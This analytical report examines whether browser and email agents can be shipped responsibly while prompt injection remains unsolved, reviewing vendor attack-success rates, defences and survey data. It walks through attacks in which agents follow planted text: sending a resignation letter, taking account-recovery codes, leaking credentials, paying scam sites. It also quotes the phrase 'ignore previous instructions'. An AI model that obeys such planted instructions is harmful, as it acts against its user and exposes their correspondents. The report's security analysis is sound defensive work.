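# Whether browser and email agents can be responsibly shipped while prompt injection is unsolved

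## What are these agents, and why can planted text still hijack them?

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates on a user's behalf. An email agent reads a user's mailbox and can draft, send, file or delete messages. Both run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and both act through the user's accounts. Their best-known weakness is prompt injection. An attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or file, the agent reads it during an ordinary task, and the model follows the instructions as though the user had given them. Vendors have released these agents to the public while admitting that they cannot rule out the attack.

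The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls coining the term "prompt injection" and complains that people now confuse it with jailbreaking, where a user tricks a chatbot into saying something its maker forbids. The user is the victim of the injections that matter here, which researchers call indirect because the text arrives through outside material.

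### What the agents read and what they can do

Claude in Chrome, an extension that Anthropic opened to all its paying customers in August 2026, is a typical browser agent. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the model can view the current page, read and type text, click links, move between pages and fill in forms, all with the user's existing logins. It no longer needs approval for each step. Instead, a second model checks every action against the original request and blocks those that do not match. Google's counterpart is auto browse, a feature of Gemini in Chrome. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says the agent works across open tabs and reaches the same sites as the user, including those where the user is already signed in. With permission, it can also sign in to other sites through Google's password manager.

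Email agents increasingly work while nobody is watching. Gemini Spark connects to Gmail and runs in the background even when the user's laptop is closed. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) gives the example of sorting a parent's school emails so that no permission-slip deadline is missed. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, is both an email agent and a browser agent, with plugins for Gmail and Outlook and its own browser. It can also start a task when an event occurs. In one example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), it updates a presentation whenever new feedback arrives by email. The two kinds of agent overlap anyway, since a browser agent with webmail open in a tab can do most of what an email agent does.

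An agent's security depends on what text it reads and what actions it can take. Strangers write much of that text, including incoming mail and its attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forum posts and any page the agent opens. The agent can take roughly the same actions the user could in the same browser, such as forwarding a confidential message, paying someone or deleting files.

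### The resignation letter

In December 2025 OpenAI published an attack on its own agentic browser (a web browser with a browser agent built in), Atlas. OpenAI has since wound Atlas down, setting 9 August 2026 as its last day and moving the agent's abilities into ChatGPT, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to search for injections that worked. The attacking model proposed a text, a simulator showed how the Atlas agent would respond, and the attacking model used that record to revise the text and try again.

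In one attack it found, the attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for an agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The email has no effect unless an agent opens it. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working in the mailbox, the agent comes across the planted email and treats its instructions as authoritative. It writes and sends the resignation letter and never writes the out-of-office reply.

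The attacker needed only an email address, not a password or malicious software. The mail system delivered the message as normal, and the agent used its existing permission from the user to send mail. OpenAI advises people to avoid broad requests, such as telling an agent to review the inbox and take whatever action it needs, because they make an attacker's work easier. But this user had made a very narrow request, for an out-of-office reply.

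This was a test, and no real employee resigned. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the class of attacks its automated attacker had found and sent it to all Atlas users, so that particular email may well fail today. But the model still receives a stranger's sentences together with the user's request. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, a 2026 paper on detecting injections, treats the presence of an injection and the success of an attack as separate events. Whether the first leads to the second depends on what the model does after reading the injected text.

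### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model has no separate inputs for instructions and for data. The software around it joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the fetched email into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the model computes a continuation of the whole sequence. Developers can put labels around the email to mark it as untrusted, but the labels are tokens too, and their effect depends on the model's training.

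Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar problem in older software that has a known fix. Many websites pass what a visitor types to a database, using a command language called SQL. If the site pastes that text directly into a command, a visitor can type a piece of SQL where a surname should go and make the database run it. The fix, which websites took many years to adopt, is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately as a value. The database cannot run that value as a command, whatever it contains.

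Nobody has an equivalent for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced engineers to expect a similar cure. A language model only predicts the next token, without the separation between instructions and data that a database has. Training a model to prioritize its user, marking untrusted passages and running detectors over them can all help, but by his account they try to impose that separation on a technology that does not contain it.

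Could better training put the distinction in? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot do so perfectly. A model begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and it uses the same table for every token. The word "send" gets the same vector whether the user typed it or a stranger did. Later layers mix in context, so a model can often work out where a sentence came from. To ask how often, the paper imagines the best possible judge, who sees one of the model's internal representations and must say whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If the two are equally common, the judge's error rate is

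$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce identical spreads of representations to 1 when the spreads never overlap. At 0 the judge is tossing a coin. At 0.98 the judge still errs once in a hundred tries. Only at exactly 1 do the errors stop.

The importance of the result depends on whether the spreads overlap. The raw vectors must overlap, since instructions and emails share a vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume that the deeper representations, where the model makes its decisions, overlap too, citing attacks that have worked on real models. They also argue that an attacker can rephrase or re-encode a message in unlimited ways, and no finite course of training can certify a model's behaviour on all of them. The proof therefore concerns whether a model can be perfect under the stated conditions,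 and doesn't estimate how often a good model will fail. It also doesn't apply to some designs, including systems in which a program outside the model decides which tools may run.

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not fully protect an email agent, because people want it to act on what emails say. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of a message that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The claim of approval is data, not an instruction, and the right action depends on whether it is true. An agent that ignores all such claims is useless for handling refunds, but if it believes them all, it will pay anyone who claims to have approval.

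To test whether existing filters could help, the two researchers built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version the sender claimed that the recipient's assistant already had authority to reply; in the other the sender said only that an automatic reply would be fine. Two detectors made by Meta scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing. The test is a little unfair because the detectors look for the typical phrasing of an injection, which these emails didn't contain, but an attacker can leave out that phrasing too. The most effective attack on the agents themselves was to forge an earlier message from the user. An attacking model wrote this message into the quoted part of an email thread, and an agent that had flagged a cruder version as prompt injection took the forged one for the user's own wishes.

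A short proof accompanies the experiments. Suppose two situations look identical to the agent, but in one the refund really has approval and in the other an attacker has made the approval up. The agent must then pay with the same probability, *p*, in both. It falls for the attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *p*, so lowering one error rate raises the other. Checking can help, for example by asking the user or looking up the approval in a company record, because a successful check makes the two situations look different. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that their theorem does not show such twin situations will always exist, but they expect them to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

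### An inherently confusable deputy

Part of this is what security engineers have long called the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a more privileged program into using its privileges. The stranger in OpenAI's demonstration could not send mail from the user's account, but got the agent to do it by writing to it.

In ordinary software, engineers can fix a confused deputy, for instance by making the program check whose authority is behind each request before acting on it. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy because it receives everything in one stream and can't reliably tell who asked for what. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker may at some point control the model, and judge the danger by the worst that someone could do with direct access to its tools. By that standard, an agent that can send mail in its user's name is far more dangerous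 than one that can only summarise a newsletter.

### The lethal trifecta

An agent has what Willison calls the lethal trifecta if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send information out. An attacker can then plant an instruction in that content for the agent to collect the data and send it to the attacker.

Even with only its basic features, an email agent meets all three conditions. A mailbox holds private data, including contracts, medical letters and password-reset links for the user's other accounts. Anyone who knows the address can put text in it, and the agent can send mail. Browser agents usually meet the conditions too. *Agentic Browser Security* (Willison, 2025) discusses an attack that researchers at the browser company Brave demonstrated on Comet, Perplexity's agentic browser. When the user asked for a summary of a Reddit thread, a comment planted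 there could make the agent find the user's email address in another tab, start an account recovery and take the resulting code from an open Gmail session.

The trifecta describes only data theft. The resignation letter attack stole no secrets and required only untrusted text and the power to act, so an agent that cannot leak anything to an attacker may still do its user a good deal of harm.

### What "unsolved" means

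Prompt injection is "unsolved" in the sense that nobody can offer a general guarantee against it, even where attacks rarely work. Models do not respond identically every time, attackers can reword their text endlessly, and a run of failed attacks is little evidence that a different kind of attack will fail. Anthropic reports that almost no attacks worked in its latest tests of Claude in Chrome with all safeguards running, but it still calls prompt injection a moving target. OpenAI puts prompt injection in the same class as scams and social engineering, and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

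A guarantee is possible for some agents. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can give reliable guarantees, so they examine what deliberately limited agents could guarantee. In one of their designs, the agent must fix its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it commits to reading the calendar and emailing that one address. A malicious calendar entry then cannot add another step or change the recipient, though it can still corrupt the text of the email. In the Atlas case, an agent that had committed to only the out-of-office reply could not have sent a letter to the chief executive.

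*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) later tries to define this promise precisely. It compares a plan-first agent with a reference agent and counts it as secure if an injection lets the attacker learn nothing about the user's data that the reference agent would not already reveal. This definition can support proofs, but it applies to agents that plan first, and many of the tasks people most want to hand over can't be planned in advance. If someone tells an agent to deal with whatever came in overnight, its next steps have to depend on what the mail says, so the guarantee no longer applies.

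Safeguards leave some residual risk, and somebody has to accept it. The vendor does so first, by releasing the product. Much of the risk then passes to the user. Google tells people who use auto browse, "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including mistakes and unexpected purchases. Some of it falls on people who have agreed to nothing, because an agent that leaks a mailbox exposes the colleagues or patients who wrote to the user. The benefits also vary widely. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Work has cut its own finance team's month-end close from days to hours, while the parent with the school emails saves perhaps a few minutes and some worry. Whether a company can responsibly ship these agents depends on whether such gains justify taking a risk it cannot remove, on behalf of users who may not understand it and correspondents who never had a say.

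## How often do injection attacks succeed?

Published attack success rates for browser agents range from zero to half of all attempts. The attack success rate is the share of injection attempts in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wants, so it depends on the test as well as the agent. Anthropic has published figures at each stage of Claude in Chrome's release. Its agents have clearly become harder to hijack over that time, but it has also changed its tests, and those changes caused some of the largest shifts in the published rates.

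### Anthropic's figures

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded in Anthropic's browser tests, with its added safeguards off and on.

| Published | Model | Attacks | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Adaptive program, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Professional attackers, 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.5% |
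| Opus 5 system card, 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Professional attackers, 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Opus 5 system card, 2026 | Opus 5 | Professional attackers, 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 3.7% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Professional attackers, 110 environments, 10 attempts each | 2.6% | 0% |

The 123 cases in the first test covered 29 attack scenarios. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes one in which an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked the reader to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and the agent deleted them without checking with the user. New safeguards stopped that attack and roughly halved the overall success rate to 11.2%, which Willison called "still a catastrophic failure rate". On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields that only the agent can see, the safeguards cut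 the rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic ran all these tests in an autonomous mode that it did not recommend, so a user who approved risky steps by hand might have fared better, but that matters less now that automatic approval is the default in the extension's side panel.

For its November 2025 figures, Anthropic used an adaptive attacker, a program that combined techniques already known to work and revised its attacks after seeing how the defence responded. The safeguards from the August pilot reduced the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while a new set reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

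The rate without safeguards then went up. In May 2026 Anthropic published the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4.8. This time professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, had written the injections. VentureBeat reported that 31.5% of attempts hijacked Opus 4.8 without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For the older Sonnet 4.6, the rate without safeguards was 50.7%.

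The later card for Opus 5 gives the same 31.5% for Opus 4.8 but puts the rate with safeguards at 0.08%. In that test Anthropic used auto mode, in which probes scan incoming text for injections and a second check blocks dangerous actions. With 129 environments and ten attempts at each, 0.08% is one success in 1,290 attempts. This figure is probably also the source of the "less than 0.08%" in Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a support page that warns users in the same passage that the chance of an attack is not zero.

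By the time Claude in Chrome became generally available, no attack in Anthropic's original test succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even with the probes and action checks switched off, so Anthropic retired the test. On the harder test that replaced it, with all safeguards running, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, but 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked those successes by hand and judged them all low in severity. In September, on a set of 110 environments, Fable 5.1 had no failures with auto mode on and Fable 5 had one in 1,100 attempts. Some of the press took the results with no successful attacks as a sign that the problem may be solved, as in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

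### Why the figures do not form a series

The results for Opus 4.5 are a good reason to distrust the apparent fall in the table's last column from 11.2% to zero in about a year. In November 2025, with the best safeguards then available, attacks on the model succeeded 1.4% of the time. When Anthropic tested the same model and safeguards against the red-teamers' attacks in 2026, the rate was 16.7%. Some of the gap may come from other changes, since Anthropic had also replaced the system that grades the attacks and let the model reason at length before acting, but most of it probably reflects better attacks. Skilled attackers could therefore have beaten the product about one time in six in November 2025, when the measured rate was 1.4%.

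Attacks from a fixed list are the easiest to defend against, because developers can train on the list or on similar attacks, so testing only against them overstates how well a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They tuned their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers, and broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The study tested defences singly, whereas Claude in Chrome combines several, and few criminals would put in that much work. Still, a near-zero success rate against old attacks was a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

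Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 has a more recent example, from coding agents. Gray Swan, a security firm, makes an automated attacker that practises on a set of 40 scenarios and then attacks them. The existing version hijacked Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts. A new version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. Probes reduced that to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 200 attempts on each of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic rightly calls this test highly permissive, since real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task they will attack.

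The zero for browsing in the same card comes from an easier test. Red-teamers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to the newer ones. With the safeguards off, some still worked on every newer model. But nobody revised them after seeing auto mode block them. The result is good evidence that auto mode stops strong attacks written for a different target, but much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who has time to test attacks on the extension and revise them.

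The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per environment. Opus 4.8's 31.5% is per attempt, but at least one of the ten attempts succeeded in 81 of the 129 environments, or 63%. The per-attempt rate applies to an attacker who gets one try, while the per-environment rate applies to one who can keep sending emails. Some rates also leave out attacks that the model never saw, for instance because it didn't scroll far enough down the page. This is reasonable for measuring the model, but it makes the product look slightly worse than it is.

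"With safeguards" has meant something different in almost every test, and some customers don't get the safeguards. VentureBeat notes that the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 applied to Anthropic's own products, while developers who build an agent on the bare model must add their own protection. Safeguards can also interfere with one another. When a request triggers a filter for hacking-related content, Fable 5.1 hands the work to an older model, usually Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. Of the 29 attacks that succeeded against Fable 5.1 in September with injection safeguards off, 21 came through such a handover, as did the one attack that beat auto mode on Fable 5.

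Reported rates can also be wrong because a test used the wrong settings. Gray Swan found that some of its runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before acting. On tasks where the model controls a computer's screen, the corrected attack success rate for Opus 5 without reasoning or probes was 3.57%, compared with 0.39% in the earlier card.

A result of zero successful attacks also has a margin of error. If the 129 environments were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet, a run with no failures would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an attacker being able to break about 2.3% of such environments within ten attempts. They aren't a random sample, because they contain attacks that somebody had already thought of.

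### What the other companies publish

OpenAI also publishes rates, but for injection in general rather than for browsing or email. Its spring 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 gave only one score, 0.963 out of 1, for known attacks arriving through connected services such as email. An earlier model scored 0.998. OpenAI has since dropped the test because recent models nearly always pass it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results from a newer test using OpenAI's own automated attacker. Attacks typed directly by a user succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, and indirect attacks 3.77% of the time.

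OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 0.21% of the indirect attacks succeeded against Astra. OpenAI also trains its models on such attacks, so a good score partly shows that the training worked on familiar material. The card's result from Gray Swan is more informative because the attacks came from outside the company. An attacker given 15 attempts at a scenario had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

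That test is the closest to a common benchmark. Gray Swan built it with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several developers, and drew the attacks from public competitions. On almost the same set of attacks, Anthropic reports success rates within 15 attempts of 1.0% against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. The best model from another company in Anthropic's comparison, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's models ran without their injection safeguards, while the others ran as their makers offer them to the public, so the comparison probably isn't biased in Anthropic's favor.

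The benchmark has limits as a measure of browser and email agents. It covers coding, software tool use and control of a computer's screen, but has no separate score for browsers. Its results also change as attacks are added. Opus 5's attack success rate was 2.0% on an earlier edition and more than doubled when Gray Swan added newer attacks.

Google itself had given no attack success rate when VentureBeat compared the companies' disclosures in spring 2026. Its material for Gemini 3 claimed better resistance to injection without a figure, so a buyer who wanted one had to look in a competitor's report. For Microsoft, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists defences, including a technique called spotlighting that separates untrusted text from the user's, but the list doesn't show how often attacks get past them. Outsiders have shown that particular attacks work on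 Perplexity's Comet, but these demonstrations don't give a success rate.

### BioShocking and other outside tests

In the best-known outside test of 2026, announced in June, the security firm LayerX tried a new attack it named BioShocking on six products. Mascellino (2026) describes the attack in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. The agent visited a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers. Once the agent was acting as if the usual rules no longer applied, the puzzle directed it to the user's private code repository at work, where it copied login credentials and passed them to the attacker. LayerX used a harmless file in place of real secrets.

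All six products failed: OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension and three smaller agentic browsers (Fellou, Genspark and Sigma). None of the agents flagged the theft as a breach of its rules.

According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied. The vendors might describe these events differently. The Next Web's *"BioShocking" tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* also reported that most of the six products were still vulnerable.

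LayerX's BioShocking attack worked on all six products, but this doesn't mean its success rate is 100%, because LayerX needed only one success on each product and designed the attack to get one. Still, it worked on Anthropic's extension only weeks after the Opus 4.8 card reported a 0.5% attack success rate with safeguards. Both results can be true because the card measured resistance to a particular set of attacks, and LayerX devised a different one. Anthropic has since added an action check to the extension, which in principle should flag an agent that starts copying credentials when it is supposed to be solving a puzzle. Repeating LayerX's test would be a good way to check this.

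Other outsiders have found attacks that injection success rates don't measure. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on several products, including some that leaked data from one website to another, and attributes them to browsers' failure to keep the agent separate from the user's logged-in accounts. A University of Washington study of seven agentic browsers also found gaps in the separation between sites. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security got Claude for Chrome to read a user's Gmail without planting any text. Another browser extension forged a mouse click, which Claude's extension treated as the user's.

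### From one attempt to many

A low rate per attempt can become a high one if the attacker tries often enough. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

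At the 11.2% success rate from August 2025, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.5%, a hundred attempts give about a 39% chance, and at 0.08%, a thousand attempts give about 55%. An attempt counts only if the agent actually reads the attack, so a person whose agent visits a thousand ordinary web pages may have faced none.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it often exaggerates the danger from repeated attempts on one target. Against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 31.5% of the time, so ten should have broken about 98% of the environments, but they broke 63%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a similar result from an earlier Gray Swan test, in which one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts about 99% after a hundred attempts, but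 the actual rate was 63%. For Opus 4.6 controlling a computer's screen, VentureBeat reported a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the two-hundredth, where the formula predicts nearly 100%.

The reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose every attempt succeeded in half of the scenarios and no attempt succeeded in the rest. The average success rate would be 50%, and the formula would predict that ten attempts break 99.9% of scenarios, but the true figure would stay at 50% however many attempts the attacker made. Real tests are less extreme, but whenever the odds of success differ between scenarios, putting the average into the formula gives too high an answer.

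Attempts can also fail to be independent because attackers and vendors learn from them. An attacker who learns from each refusal will write a better email next time, which raises *p*. The vendor can lower *p* by noticing the failed attempts and blocking whatever they have in common. Anthropic argues that real attackers have a harder time than its testers because every extra attempt adds to the risk of detection. That is fair for an attacker who repeatedly targets one company's agent, but less reassuring for one who buys a subscription, practises in private on their own copy of the product, and sends only the version that works.

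An attacker may not care which mailbox is compromised. If 100,000 people's agents read the same malicious email and each has a 0.08% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect about 80 successes. That average holds even if the attempts aren't independent. But because the agents share the same model and safeguards, they are likely to fail together, with most emails fooling no agents and an occasional one fooling thousands.

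## Has injection harmed real users?

Researchers have found thousands of live web pages that carry instructions for AI models, some of them written by criminals. But none of the main surveys identifies a user who lost money or data because a browser or email agent followed such instructions. Researchers have also demonstrated many attacks; Constantin counts four teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. This evidence shows that attacks can work and that people have tried them, but not that they have harmed users.

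### What people have planted on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest survey so far. It covers 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers searched them for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the attack. That left 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. These pages came from only 285 sites, and the sites' own operators had written about four-fifths of the injections.

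To learn what the injections were for, Khodayari and colleagues added pages from two search engines that scan internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387 injections. More than half were meant to spoil the output of models that read the page, for instance by making them return random numbers. About 4,100 were instructions not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,100 were meant to expose bots by getting them to identify themselves. Another 1,500 promoted a product, a website or a job candidate. Only 13 were meant to extract confidential information, and nine of those targeted only the model's standing instructions. Most of the injections came out of a dispute between website owners and the companies whose programs copy their pages.

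Google reached a similar view in April 2026 after scanning several editions of the same archive. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether the text looked out of place, and had people check the results. Most of what it found was pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep bots away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete the reader's files, but the attempts were crude, and many seemed to be experiments by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no page counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

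*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more worrying. It describes 12 cases from the company's own internet monitoring. One page contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another contained instructions to buy running shoes. A scam advertisement for "military glasses" contained 24 separate injections meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Of all the attempts Unit 42 detected, 28.6% aimed to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation. Unit 42 doesn't state how many pages it examined, so these percentages show the mix of attacks but not how common attacks are. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* doesn't show that either, because its researchers searched for trigger phrases and reported ten of the results.

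Traps for agents are still rare on the web, at one page in 124,000, and most of them are harmless to users, though Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with them. These methods would miss the most careful attackers, who can avoid the well-known phrases or show the malicious text only to agents. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login and most social media. None of these surveys covers email, which has no public archive to search, so there is no comparable estimate of how often attacks reach email agents.

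### Did any agent obey?

Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections they had found, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models reading plain text did worst, at 8%, while commercial models from companies such as OpenAI obeyed in 5 of 800 runs. None of the models had an agent's tools, and obeying could mean something as minor as switching to German.

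Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a test that comes closer to theft. The security company found a scam site posing as the documentation for a piece of Python software. Hidden text instructed any agent reading the page to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. Zscaler built its own agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and sent it to the site using each of 26 models. The agent paid with four of them, including two versions of Google's Gemini. The scam site was real, but the test ran in a sandbox with no real money.

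Even so, the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists the case as causing "financial losses". An AI model wrote that summary. Researchers who checked the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet found some payments but none for the amount the page requested, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. The site also took cards, and card payments would not appear in that wallet, so it may have had victims, but nobody has identified any. The number of entries in such a database is therefore not a reliable count of victims.

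### The closest cases

In early December 2026, a developer found that the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud was injecting instructions into its own customers' agents, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). Through error messages in its command-line tool, which customers use to manage cloud services by typing commands, the company asked AI agents for the user's login name, internet address and code repository, and for the agent's own instructions. Alibaba Cloud called the messages a countermeasure against automated abuse and promised to stop sending them. The developer supplied none of this information, but the company hasn't disclosed whether anyone else's agent did.

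| Case | Did an agent obey? | Confirmed loss to a user |
|---|---|---|
| Scam advertisement aimed at AI reviewers (Unit 42) | No confirmed case | None |
| Fake Python documentation (Zscaler) | With 4 of 26 models, in a sandbox | None |
| Fake site for DeBank, a cryptocurrency service (Zscaler) | 2 of 26 models rated it genuine in some tests | None |
| Alibaba Cloud error messages (The Hacker News) | No confirmed case | None |
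| BioShocking (LayerX) | All six products, in a demonstration | None; the file was harmless |

Only the last case involved browser agents that the public uses, and LayerX staged it. As of December 2026, these cases have caused no confirmed losses.

### How many hijackings should we expect?

A rough estimate needs three numbers. If people give their agents *N* tasks a day, a share *q* of those tasks meets an attack, and a share *p* of the attacks succeeds, the expected number of hijackings a day is

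$$H = N \times q \times p.$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that agents carry out 10 million tasks a day, one in 100,000 tasks includes an attack, and 0.5% of attacks succeed. Agents would then face 100 attacks a day, and attackers would hijack an agent once every two days on average, or about 180 times a year.

Of the three numbers, *q*, the share of tasks that encounter an attack, is the least known, and estimates of it are mostly guesswork. A vendor can count its tasks and measure the success rate in tests, although published rates depend heavily on who writes the attacks. The survey's figure of one page in 124,000 is a poor substitute for *q* because most of those pages weren't written to harm the user. If each task involved one randomly chosen page, that figure would give a hijacking about every two and a half days. But Khodayari and colleagues found attempts to extract confidential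 information on just ten pages, which is at most one in 120 million of those they searched. With that lower rate, the same calculation gives one hijacking every six and a half years.

So the answer changes about a thousandfold depending on what counts as an attack, and agents don't choose pages at random. A task may involve dozens of pages, which raises *q*, but agents probably spend much of their time on popular sites, which lowers it because those sites carry fewer injections. Scammers can also push their pages up the search results, as they did in both of Zscaler's cases. Email differs because the attacker picks the recipient and doesn't have to wait for an agent to visit a page.

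The success rate also has to be measured on attacks like the ones it is used to estimate. A rate measured against professional red-teamers is probably too high for a crude line of text telling a model to delete everything. Skilled criminals succeed more often than that kind of crude text does in tests, so they need a higher estimate.

Some hijackings also do more harm than others. The 180 a year in the invented example would cost users about $550 in total if each took $3, like the fake licence, and about $900,000 if each took $5,000, like the PayPal demand. The loss from a leaked mailbox is harder to price, especially when it contains other people's secrets.

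### Does the lack of known victims justify shipping?

There is a reasonable argument that hijackings are not both common and harmful, because no one has yet produced a victim. Companies have offered browser agents to the public for more than a year, and people get some benefit from them every day. Security firms have been looking hard for attacks, and since they sell protection, they would gain a good deal from finding a victim.

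How much this proves depends on how many hijackings become public. Take the invented 180 a year again, and suppose one in ten comes to light. We would expect 18 public cases, and the chance of seeing none would be practically zero. If only one in a hundred comes to light, we would expect about two, and there would be a 16% chance of seeing none. At one in a thousand, that chance rises to 83%, and a year without a known victim tells us almost nothing. (These figures assume that hijackings happen independently. If they come in bursts, a quiet year is even weaker evidence.)

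Only a small share of cases may well become public. A user would soon hear about a resignation letter sent to the chief executive, but someone whose agent copies a few emails to a stranger may never find out. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the scammers may have kept their price between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit. A victim who went back to check might find nothing. About 87% of the injections in the survey by Khodayari and colleagues were invisible to an ordinary visitor, and about a third of those in pages' main text were gone when the researchers reloaded the pages in January 2026. The victim could easily blame a stolen card or an ordinary mistake by the model.

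Security firms have trouble finding victims because they mostly see the malicious pages, not what a customer's agent did after reading them. Vendors are better placed to find victims, but the attack rates that Anthropic and OpenAI publish come from tests rather than customers' sessions. Data-protection law can require a company to report a leak of personal information, but only once the company knows about it, and companies have no general duty to publish how many agents were hijacked. Victims who lose a small amount, such as $3, probably won't report it.

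Even a complete record of the past year's attacks would not reliably predict next year's, because attackers target the systems people use. Google points out that criminals weigh the effort of an attack against what they gain from it. Until recently, injection was difficult, and a compromised AI system often couldn't do much for the attacker. Google expects more and better attacks as agents grow more capable and criminals use AI to automate their own work.

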